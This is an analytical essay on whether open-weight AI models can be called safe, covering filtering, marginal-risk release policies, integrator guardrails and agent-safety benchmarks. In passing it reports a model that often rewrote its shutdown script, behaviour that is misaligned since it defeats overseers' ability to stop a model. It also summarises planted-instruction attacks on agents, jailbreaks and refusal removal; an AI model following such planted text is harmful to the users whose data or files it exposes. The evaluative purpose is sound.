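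*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) offers some evidence that it might. The researchers withheld cybersecurity papers and other specialist text from models of up to 5 billion parameters, and filtering lowered performance on the removed subjects more in larger models. But they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could break into computer systems, and they left general code in the training data. They also gave their simulated attacker only about half a million tokens, and they expect that substantially more would partly restore the lost performance.

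Even in biology, whether filtering works depends on how the developer does it. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's worst-case study found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

### Ignorance without refusal

Filtering training data doesn't teach a model to refuse. A filtered model may try to answer a dangerous question about biology and get it wrong. An evaluator who counts refusals would record this as a failure, even though the answer is useless to an attacker. The same model may give good advice on committing fraud, because the filter didn't remove text on that subject.

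Developers can also train a filtered model to refuse requests. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, and the model that had never seen medical words learned to do so about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one. The model trained with whole documents removed learned poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Whichever filter a developer uses, anyone who has the weights can remove these refusals, leaving only the missing knowledge as an obstacle.

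### When "safe under any modification" is true

Taken literally, the phrase is false of almost any model, but it can be a reasonable summary in two situations.

One sense of "safe" is that the capability is absent and the checkpoint gives an attacker no useful start on acquiring it. A low test score isn't enough to establish this. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had little of the relevant knowledge, but they could already read English and follow a scientific argument, which makes new knowledge much easier to teach. A better example is a 26-million-parameter model that Roland and colleagues trained on children's stories, because someone who wanted help with a weapon would gain practically nothing by starting from it.

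The other is that the model resists modification up to a stated budget, and that this budget is larger than any relevant attacker has. Which attackers are relevant depends on how the model is used. *Deep Ignorance* provides fairly good evidence that filtering holds up when a company retrains the model on its own harmless documents. Filtering may also be enough against a hobbyist who has no suitable data and doesn't know how to train a model. It is not enough against a competent team with the right text and $1,000, or against a hobbyist who downloads the model that team modified.

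## Inkling and DeepSeek's release policy: safe compared with what is already public

A developer who knows that cheap retraining will defeat a model's safeguards can still argue that releasing the model does little harm, because attackers can already download an equally capable one. Two companies made this argument about marginal risk central in 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by Mira Murati, used it in July to explain why it had released Inkling, its first open-weight model. In December, DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its future models by comparing them with existing ones.

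### Marginal and absolute risk

Let R(S) be the harm to expect in a year when S is the set of publicly available models. The marginal risk of releasing a checkpoint w is:

R(S ∪ {w}) − R(S)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals commit 200 serious frauds a year with existing models and would commit 202 after a new model is released. The new model's marginal risk is two frauds a year. This is true even if criminals prefer the new model and use it for 150 of the 202 frauds, as long as 148 of those 150 would have happened anyway with other models.

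The difference is the right number for deciding whether to release the model. Withholding the weights would prevent two frauds, which the developer can weigh against what researchers and small companies would lose. But few people would call the model safe if they knew that criminals used it for 150 frauds a year.

Whether a model counts as safe by this standard also depends on the order of release. Suppose that either of two equally capable models would enable the same attack. The second one released adds no risk, and its developer can truthfully say so, even though the attack would not happen if neither model were released.

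### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Inkling accepts text, images and audio, and replies in text. It has 975 billion parameters, and according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), even a compressed copy needs at least 600 GB of GPU memory. The company released the model on 15 July and explained its reasoning on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

The explanation separates the question "Is the model safe?" from "Is the ecosystem ready?" The first covers what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. The second covers whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and whether researchers have developed AI tools for defence. A model that is too risky to release this year might be acceptable next year, with the same weights, if defences improve.

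Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare the ecosystem, but that wider access also makes those models available to more people who might misuse them. The company proposes to release models in stages, with options such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on its own servers and access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

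Thinking Machines mainly asked whether publishing Inkling's weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It chose this question, which is narrower than whether the model is safe on its own, because Inkling was not among the most capable models.

The company's own tests had three parts. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured what the model knew and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Inkling performed similarly to other open-weight models in all three parts.

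Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users about topics such as suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

Thinking Machines then ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

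This conclusion resembles a modification claim, except that the threshold is what attackers could make from other public models. Let M(w) be the maximum of C(v), the dangerous capability of a derivative v, over all v in Reach(w, B). The claim is then:

M(w) ≤ M(u) + m

Here u is the public model that gives an attacker the best starting point, and m is the largest addition that counts as immaterial. A fair test would retrain the new model and u with the same budget. The word "material" does not specify how large m is.

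### What the published scores support

The model card makes the conclusion plausible for text and code. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8%, while GLM-5.2, which was already downloadable, scored 82.7%. An attacker who wanted help with computing tasks would have had little reason to switch to Inkling.

The comparison is less clear for audio because the card has no audio scores for any other open-weight model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), published two weeks later with a smaller model, includes scores for one such model, MiMo V2.5, which scored 30.4% on an audio benchmark where Inkling scored 56.6%. Better understanding of speech is probably not very dangerous in a model that replies only in text, but a developer has to check each ability separately for advances. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's ability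 to handle several media, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful capabilities easier to use.

The card also gives refusal scores. On the adversarial part of a safety benchmark called FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0%, and the other five open-weight models scored between 36.0% and 77.6%. These scores are good evidence for a default-behaviour claim, at least relative to those five models. They have little bearing on the marginal risk from a skilled attacker, who can remove the refusals from any of the six models.

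Thinking Machines built variants of Inkling with suppressed refusals to estimate its underlying abilities in weapons and hacking. Their scores would be more relevant evidence, but the card mentions the variants without reporting any. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than those he had come to expect from American AI companies.

Thinking Machines also uses the comparison for everyday safety. Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that a user presents as role-play or phrases indirectly, and the card describes this as consistent with any open-weight model. An integrator building a tutoring app needs to know how often this happens, so the comparison is little help. The card is more useful when it recommends adding input and output filters, monitoring use, and testing the model on the intended task and with the intended users.

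### DeepSeek's rules for services and downloads

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December. The policy requires one approval to offer a model through the company's hosted services and another to release its weights for download.

The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek counts deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals as loss of control, as 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*.

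According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), evaluators ask in each domain what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the protections available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The last answer can differ between the two channels, so DeepSeek must switch off its servers' filters when it tests every model it plans to release openly, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

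This requirement rules out the mistake, described earlier, of using a guarded service's results as evidence that a bare checkpoint is safe. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the tests reflect how downstream users could run the model. But some of those users will also retrain it, so a claim that the model stays safe after modification would need tests of modified versions too.

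### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each candidate with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models that people can use through an API. For a given domain, let C be the candidate's level, O the level of the strongest open-weight model and F the level of the leading closed model.

| Tier | Comparison | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | C < O | The standard safety assessment |
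| L2 | O ≤ C < F | A red-line analysis; protections, preferably ones that still work after release; testing without guardrails; considering a phased release; approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | C ≥ F | A red-line analysis showing a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally; approval from the ethics committee |

A red line is a limit that applies regardless of what other models can do. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute a different version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

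The accounts differ on what C measures. 程 describes L1 as a lower risk than the strongest open-weight model, while 刘 describes it as a lower capability. The difference could matter for a model like V4 Pro 0813, which trailed the best open-weight models in capability but often rewrote its shutdown script. It would be L1 for loss of control if judged by capability, but might be in a higher tier if judged by risk.

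### An imagined model

Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model from 0 to 100 for dangerous capability in each domain. All the numbers are invented, and the reference scores may come from different models in different domains.

| Domain | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 60 | 85 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 48 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
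| Harmful manipulation | 74 | 66 | 73 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 52 | 68 | L1 |

The new model's average score is 56, below the open-weight reference average of about 58. A rule based on overall ability would put it in the lowest tier, even though it is better at manipulation than any existing model. DeepSeek avoids this by setting a separate tier for each domain.

The weights are a single download, so DeepSeek can't release the model for biology and withhold it for manipulation. To release the weights, DeepSeek would have to meet the L3 conditions, or reduce the model's skill at manipulation and test it again. Meanwhile, it could offer the model as a hosted service if that service passed a separate assessment.

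A model's tier can change even when its abilities don't. If a closed model scoring 80 for manipulation appears next month, the new model, which scored 74, falls from L3 to L2. If another company then publishes an open-weight model scoring 75, the new model falls to L1. A statement that a model is L1 should therefore include a date.

The rule also gives odd results if open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Once O equals F, no candidate can be L2, so a candidate one point below both is L1 while one that matches them is L3. Open-weight models are only months behind overall, so this could happen in at least one domain fairly soon.

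### Adding nothing new and still being dangerous

In the imagined biology result, the new model scores 48 and the strongest open-weight model scores 55. If the red line is at 45, both models are over it. Comparing their scores alone can't show this, and the red-line analysis begins only at L2.

The safety of existing models is uncertain. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it had assessed were in the "yellow zone", the range before the red line, for biological and chemical risk, and said that firmer conclusions would need more detailed work. A developer who shows only that a new model matches those models therefore could not rule out that it is in the yellow zone too.

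Some of the public models used as a baseline may have had little assessment. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The next developer could then compare its model with those. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing release decisions on demonstrated safety and the context of the risk rather than on ideology or precedent. A comparison with public models relies partly on precedent, because other companies decided to publish them.

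Withholding a model often achieves nothing when attackers can already download one that is at least as capable, but it can still matter if the withheld model is easier to use. Thinking Machines Lab gives Inkling-Small a score of 40% on a general index of ability, compared with 41% for Inkling, so comparing capability alone would show almost nothing new. But the compressed version of Inkling-Small needs 180 GB of GPU memory instead of 600 GB, so more people can afford to run it.

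### Ten small steps

The Inkling-Small card lists Inkling, which had been public for 15 days, among the open-weight models used for comparison. Including it did no obvious harm, because the two models are about equally capable, but it shows how quickly a release can become part of the baseline for the next one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous capability, and ten more models follow, each scoring 3 points higher than the last. Every developer considers an increase of less than 5 points small, and the red line is at 60.

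| Release | Score | Addition to the previous model | Addition since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 58 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 61 | 3 | 21 |
| 10 | 70 | 3 | 30 |

All ten releases pass the 5-point rule, yet together they add 30 points and cross the red line at the seventh. If developers had always compared with the starting model, the second release would have failed. That might be too strict, since the second release, at 46, is far below the red line. A fixed limit at 60 would have allowed six releases and stopped the seventh.

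Measurement error makes the steps harder to notice. On a test of 400 independent questions, the difference between two models that score about 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Each developer could honestly report that its model was in line with existing ones. The 30-point rise would be clear only to someone who compared the last model with the first.

Transformer makes this objection to OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models, calling it "a moving target" set within internal frameworks without outside oversight.

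DeepSeek's policy handles this series better than the 5-point rule does. If the leading closed model scores 90 throughout, every release is L2 because it outscores the strongest existing open-weight model. Each release therefore needs a red-line analysis, which the seventh should fail.

The rule is weaker when other companies don't follow it. Suppose they publish the seventh and eighth models, which score 61 and 64. DeepSeek could then classify a model scoring 63 as L1, although the same model would have been L2 a few months earlier and would probably have failed the red-line analysis. DeepSeek would still have to do its standard assessment, but the comparison would no longer trigger the stricter one.

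The policy partly addresses this by requiring DeepSeek to record a risk's severity and likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the marginal and cumulative contributions. The cumulative contribution could reveal the 30-point rise if DeepSeek counts from a fixed date and includes other companies' releases. If each company counted only its own releases, ten companies taking one step each would each record 3 points. Recording a total also doesn't stop a release unless someone has set a limit.

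Thinking Machines Lab calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and its question about the ecosystem covers some of what else is needed. A thirty-point rise in the baseline might be tolerable over ten years if organisations learned to patch faster and defenders used each new model to find flaws first, but ten months would leave much less time for this. The baseline can therefore rise without an equal rise in harm, but a developer who relies on this needs evidence that defences have kept up.

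The company's published steps towards readiness are modest so far. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits on its fine-tuning service for work that includes strengthening models' defensive skills more than their offensive ones. In November, the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model whose weights it intended to publish the following week, after outside testing was complete. A week may be enough to finish those tests, but it gives hospitals and software companies almost no time to prepare.

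### Expert judgement and unpublished evidence

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. This is defensible, since a benchmark can be out of date within months and a developer can train a model to do well on it. But two competent teams could put the same model in different tiers, because experts must decide which tests represent a domain, whether a 2-point lead is real, how close a model is to a red line and how wide the margin of safety should be.

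Outsiders will see only part of the reasoning. DeepSeek has promised to state in each model card which risks it evaluated, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why it released the model. It has not committed to publishing the full safety-margin analyses for its most capable models. For an L3 release, that analysis is the main evidence that the weights are safe enough to publish.

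The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams including safety, legal, models and products, and can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek also requires a model's evaluators to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. That should reduce pressure on the evaluators, but the committee that approves the release still consists mostly of company staff. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

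Readers of Inkling's model card have to trust the company about how much counts as "material" and about the results for weapons and hacking. A marginal claim that others could check might read, "On 15 July 2026, after the same $50,000 of retraining, Inkling scored no more than 2 points above GLM-5.2 on a named test of finding software flaws." Another team could repeat that experiment even after both models were out of date, because both sets of weights would still be available.

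## Llama and the responsible integrator

Meta's assurances about its Llama models depend on the companies that build with them. In the model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta writes that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and should be part of a system "with additional guardrails as required". ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, keeps a copy of this wording.

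Meta has held this position since at least 2024, when its *Responsible Use Guide* described Llama as part of a broader system. In August 2026 the company released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on consumer hardware. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, recommends deploying it "not as an endpoint in itself" but inside a system with guardrails that suit the use.

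These are integrator claims. In the earlier notation, they mean that H(P, Q) ≤ t for every product P whose makers carry out the duties D. To test such a claim, an outsider needs to know what D contains.

### What Meta asks of integrators

Meta supplies some of the guardrails itself. Llama Guard is a model that classifies text and images as safe or unsafe, Prompt Guard looks for inputs that try to override a model's instructions, and Code Shield looks for insecure code. Llama Guard 4 can check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. NVIDIA points out that checking only the answer allows the model to respond sensibly to a bad prompt.

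These tools have limits too. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 isn't designed to classify an image without text, and any accompanying text should be in English. Meta expects developers who work in other languages to do their own testing. An integrator therefore has to test the filter as well as the model.

The main duties in the Llama and Muse Glimmer documents differ a good deal in how binding they are.

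| Duty | Status | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add guardrails that suit the product | Recommendation | Only by testing the product |
| Test the product for its own uses and languages | Recommendation | Only if the integrator publishes the results |
| Have a person confirm an agent's irreversible actions | Recommendation (Muse Glimmer) | By using the product |
| Assess and reduce risks to users under 18 | Stated responsibility (Muse Glimmer) | Only if the integrator publishes the assessment |
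| Avoid prohibited uses, such as running an electricity grid | Licence term (Llama) | Sometimes |
| Display "Built with Llama" | Licence term (Llama) | Easily |

The integrator's easiest duty to check has the least to do with safety. Adding guardrails is the most important duty, but it is also the vaguest, because Meta asks for them "as required" and leaves the integrator to decide what is required. This makes the safety claim hard to refute, because if a product causes harm, Meta can reply that its maker must have left out a required guardrail. A testable claim would name the filters, their settings and the harm rate to expect with them in place.

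Meta has done some of the work for such a version. It built adversarial test sets and evaluated systems that combined Muse Glimmer with filters on prompts and answers, but the card doesn't name the filters or give the scores. The card reports that attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time on Siren AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. The rate was 25.6% for Gemma4-31B and 40.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. These figures probably describe the models without filters. If so, an integrator who adds nothing gets an agent that is hijacked in more than a quarter of such tests.

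Adding nothing is also the easiest option. The page for Muse Glimmer includes commands that download and start the model and connect it to popular agent software, but none of them adds a filter. The integrator may also be a lone hobbyist, with no compliance department to read the developer guide. In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that it runs on Apple desktop computers.

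### What the licence can enforce

Llama comes with a custom licence and an acceptable use policy. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage the city of Burlington's grid. The policy prohibits this because the grid is critical infrastructure, and government certification does not change that. Researchers and public bodies whose plans fall under a prohibition can ask Meta for permission.

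Meta has little way to discover a breach because it cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy. Nor can it tell from its own records what share of integrators use guardrails, though the overall rate of harmful answers depends heavily on that share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that products with guardrails answer 1% of harmful requests, products without them answer 20%, and all products receive equal traffic. At least 79% of products would then need guardrails to keep the overall rate at or below 5%.

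Meta may find it hard to act even on a breach it knows about. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, using the model counts as agreeing to the policy. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link and may never have noticed. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, which weakens any licence that relies on copyright.

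Llama's custom licence includes its use policy, but Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and refers developers to a separate usage policy. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence and the policy conflict, because Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and modify the work and lists all the conditions for passing it on, which leaves no room for a policy that forbids particular uses. Meta has thus given up most of its legal control over a model built to act autonomously, while asking integrators to take more care with it.

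A licence can still do some good, because a large company with a legal department will probably obey the terms whether or not a court would enforce them. But it is unlikely to deter a person who wants to commit fraud, who has already accepted the risk of breaking more serious rules.

### Can safety be a property of a model?

The best-known argument for putting safety measures outside the model comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024. It is mainly about misuse, and its leading example is a phishing email.

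1. Whether a request is misuse often depends on what the person will do with the answer. An email that asks a colleague to open a link about an urgent deadline is harmless if the link leads to a schedule and harmful if it leads to malware.
2. The person asking controls what the model sees, and can leave out the page behind the link.
3. The model then receives the same request from an honest office worker and a criminal, so it has to help both or refuse both.
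4. Refusing both would mean refusing to write ordinary emails. The defence has to come from somewhere with more context, such as an email scanner that checks the link.

They make the same point about biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker needs to ask are about general laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it gave no help. Someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

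The third step is sound, but the fourth depends on numbers. Let m be the share of people sending a given request who mean harm, h the expected harm from helping one of them, and b the benefit from helping an honest person. Refusing everyone is worthwhile if:

m × h > (1 − m) × b

Suppose that one request in a thousand is malicious, and let b be the benefit of helping an honest person. If helping a phisher write an email does 100 times as much harm as helping an honest worker does good, the expected harm is 0.1b and the expected benefit is about b, so the model should write the email. If the request is for a method of making a virus more contagious, and helping a malicious person does a million times b in harm, the expected harm is 1,000b and the model should refuse, even though there is no more evidence about the person's purpose than in the first case.

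Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule, then withdrew it because a model can't detect whether the subject consented. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off. They kept exceptions for memorised copyrighted text and for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material.

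The virus example is also weaker than it looks. An attacker can divide the project into a hundred ordinary questions, each with a small h, so that the calculation for each one resembles the calculation for the email. Someone who sees all hundred together is more likely to recognise the project, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring by the host much easier than building safety into the model.

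Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with the essay "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property". O'Keefe notes that people can intervene in the model, in the system around it, or in the setting where someone uses it. Intervening in the model makes sense for some risks but not others. Finding the best point to intervene takes skill and care in each case, so O'Keefe considers blanket statements that exclude any of them unhelpful.

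The two essays partly answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can judge safety by examining a model alone, and O'Keefe asks whether changing a model can make people safer. One can consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second. Narayanan and Kapoor nearly do, since they say that aligning models is not useless. The remaining disagreement is about how often the model is the best place to intervene.

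*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which Kapoor and Joseph Spisak of Meta co-wrote, later took a position between the two. It describes safety as at least as much a property of the system as of the model, but calls the underlying safety of the base model "crucial".

### Both arguments applied to an open release

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on two kinds of outside defence. One is monitoring by the model's host, which attackers can avoid by running an open model on their own computer. The other is defence at the target, such as an email scanner, which works equally well whichever model wrote the email. Their argument about phishing therefore still holds fairly well for open models. But the people who maintain those scanners are not integrators and never agreed to any duties. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences place a great burden on the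 rest of society.

One of their examples is out of date. In 2024 they judged that open models added little to the risk of people finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but that judgment is hard to defend after GLM-5.3.

O'Keefe's point becomes stronger in one respect, because safeguards in the weights are the only ones certain to come with the download. They protect the customers of an integrator who never adds a filter. They do little against someone who deliberately removes them, unless the developer has kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model and the attacker has a small budget.

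Meta's claim therefore applies to honest integrators whose users are honest or careless. It barely applies to an attacker who runs the model alone, because no one makes the attacker add guardrails or context.

François and colleagues explain why even honest integrators find the work difficult. Safety tools for open models often duplicate one another or don't work together, which makes them hard to install, whereas most closed models reached through an API include some filtering. New uses also create problems that no existing filter was designed to catch. Medical transcription tools, for example, have added invented treatments to patients' records.

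### One model in four kinds of agent software

If safety depends on the system, the same model should behave differently in different software. Zhou, Ke and colleagues tested this in *AgentS4D* (2026) with agents that do office work. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that manages its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. In July 2026, the researchers ran each of the 20 combinations of four harnesses and five models once on the same 328 cases.

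Each case starts with a legitimate task, such as writing a manual from a folder of documents. The researchers then plant an attacker's text in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on "skill", the agent's long-term memory or a connected tool service. A checker hidden from the agent records forbidden actions, such as leaking data or deleting files. In some cases, a blocked attempt also counts as unsafe.

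Of the 6,560 runs, 68.0% were unsafe. The published counts give these rates for each model:

| Model | Safest harness | Least safe harness | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 46.3% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 58.2% | 65.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 66.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 83.2% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.5% | 89.9% | 83.4% |

The pre-August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro was unsafe in 251 cases with Claude Code and 295 with Codex. Thirteen of the Claude Code runs were inconclusive, but even if all of them had been unsafe, the gap would still be about 9 percentage points. A safety figure for this model as an agent therefore means little without the name of the harness. But for GPT-5.5, the harness made almost no difference.

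The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of harness. Averaged over the five models, the harnesses ranged from 66.0% to 70.9%, while the models ranged from 48.8% to 83.4%. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that safety depends on the combination, and no harness was best for every model, but an integrator with time for only one decision should have focused on choosing the model. This fits O'Keefe's view better than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

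This doesn't refute Meta's claim. The researchers tested no Meta model and added no safety instructions or defences, so nobody in the experiment carried out the integrator's duties. They also automated the responses to permission prompts, which removed the human confirmation that Meta recommends. The results describe integrators who install popular software without changing it. They are still relevant to Meta because it advertises Muse Glimmer as compatible with OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two of the four harnesses.

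The 68% depends heavily on how the researchers wrote and scored the cases. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a separate benchmark that also has 328 cases, reports attack success rates of 1.3% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13.4% for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Differences between combinations of harness and model on one benchmark are more informative than the absolute rates.

An integrator would miss most of these failures in ordinary acceptance testing, which checks that the manual is correct and the spreadsheet adds up. In AgentS4D, 97% of the unsafe runs still completed the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro in Hermes had the highest completion rate of any combination, 98.5%, but about 90% of its completed runs were unsafe.

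Attack success also depended on the route. When the researchers hid instructions in an add-on skill, 98.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 46.5% when they hid them in a tool service. These rates exclude inconclusive runs and safe runs in which the agent may never have encountered the planted text. A company can easily block the first route by refusing to install skills from strangers. A duty to do so would be much more useful than a duty to add guardrails "as required".

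### When the integrator fine-tunes the model

Integrators often fine-tune a model on their own material, for instance to make it answer in a company's style or call the company's software correctly. Researchers found in 2023 that this training can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless, so the developer's test results may not apply to the model a careful integrator deploys.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) measured how much safety public fine-tunes have lost. It compared Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eight of its relatives on benchmarks of harmful requests, jailbreaks and planted instructions. The relatives averaged 4.9 points lower on a standardised safety score, where higher is safer.

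That average overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. It includes the original base model, which had never received the safety training in the first place, and an "abliterated" version, whose maker set out to remove its refusals. Without these two the average loss is 3.3 points. A single model accounts for most of that, and without it the loss falls to 1.1 points. The individual results vary widely:

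- A coding model lost 3.1 points.
- Two models for function calling, which means producing commands for other software, lost 1.1 and 5.7 points.
- A model called Vikhr-Instruct gained 6.2 points.

The abliterated version lost only 1.9 points, less than the coding model did. Either the removal hardly worked, or the original model already complied so often that its score had little room to fall, or the score misses much of what people mean by refusal. In any of these cases, a small drop in this score is weak evidence that a model still refuses.

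Han and Takahashi found no average loss of safety among fine-tunes of a small Qwen model. Those models had mainly become more likely to refuse harmless requests, which drives away an integrator's customers rather than putting them at risk. The sample was skewed toward well-documented models, and the main comparison covered only models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the study can't give a reliable rate for the thousands of larger derivatives online. But it shows that an integrator can't predict the size or even the direction of the change just from knowing that a model was fine-tuned.

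The integrator therefore has to test again, and a quick check isn't enough. Suppose fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 8%. A tester would need about 1,050 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 prompts per version, the expected counts of harmful answers are 2.5 and 4, which are too close to tell the two models apart.

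Guardrails are useful here because fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. If a filter stops 90% of harmful answers from either version, users see harmful answers at rates of 0.5% and 0.8%. Meta's advice is most convincing in this situation, provided the filter still detects the new model's harmful answers. That too needs testing, for example when the integrator has trained the model to write in a language the filter handles badly.

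### A filter tested as a chatbot

Integrators can also go wrong by choosing a model made for a different job. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are versions of gpt-oss for classifying content, for example as a filter around another model. OpenAI recommends the original gpt-oss models for chat, and warns in its model card that developers may need to add protections even to those models.

Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested the safeguard models as chatbots anyway, alongside the originals. The testers used jailbreaks and planted instructions, and added no filters or special prompts. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

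| Model | Single prompt | Several turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.3% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.2% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.6% | 91.8% |

All four multi-turn figures correspond to whole numbers out of 98, so Cisco may have run 98 conversations with each model. The safeguard models were easier to attack than the originals, and if Cisco did run 98 conversations with each, chance would not easily explain the differences.

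Cisco acknowledges that the models are not intended for chat, but defends the test by arguing that anyone can download them and deploy them as chatbots, whatever OpenAI recommends. That is true, but whether the failure refutes a safety claim depends on the specific claim.

Cisco's result refutes a claim that gpt-oss-safeguard is safe however people use it. It would also refute a default-behaviour claim whose inputs Q included jailbreaks in conversation, but OpenAI recommends against using the models for conversation. The integrator claim is unaffected because it covers only companies that follow the instructions, and a company that runs the filter as a chatbot has ignored them. To refute that claim, Cisco would have had to use the models as classifiers and show that harmful text got past them.

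But developers can't dismiss every failure in this way. Engineers normally design for foreseeable mistakes as well as correct use. One foreseeable mistake is that a hurried integrator will take a model called "safeguard" for the safer chatbot. Cisco's result is a useful warning to that integrator, but it matters less for malicious use, because someone who wants a compliant chatbot can retrain the ordinary gpt-oss.

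Cisco recommends its own product, AI Defense, for the layered protection that it says open-weight models need. The multi-turn results for the ordinary gpt-oss models support the general advice to add protections, since OpenAI made those models for chat. The results don't show how much AI Defense would help, because Cisco tested the models without it.

### What a fuller model card would add

An integrator gets most of what it knows about a model from the model card. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on the hosting site Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all the models had a card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific content, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. The researchers judged the depth of a card by counting keywords, a crude measure because a card can mention bias or weapons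 without reporting a test.

Critics object that many model cards contain warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested the model, what went wrong or which attacks got past its safeguards. An integrator can't do much with such a warning, because role-play, long conversations and planted instructions each call for a different guardrail, and the warning doesn't indicate which of them to worry about.

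Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" with three main parts. The first describes the model's heritage, including the models it came from and any that supplied its training data. The second explains where its safety training came from. The third reports safety tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. They would combine this card with standard use policies and licences written for open-weight models, so that the restrictions no longer contradict the licence.

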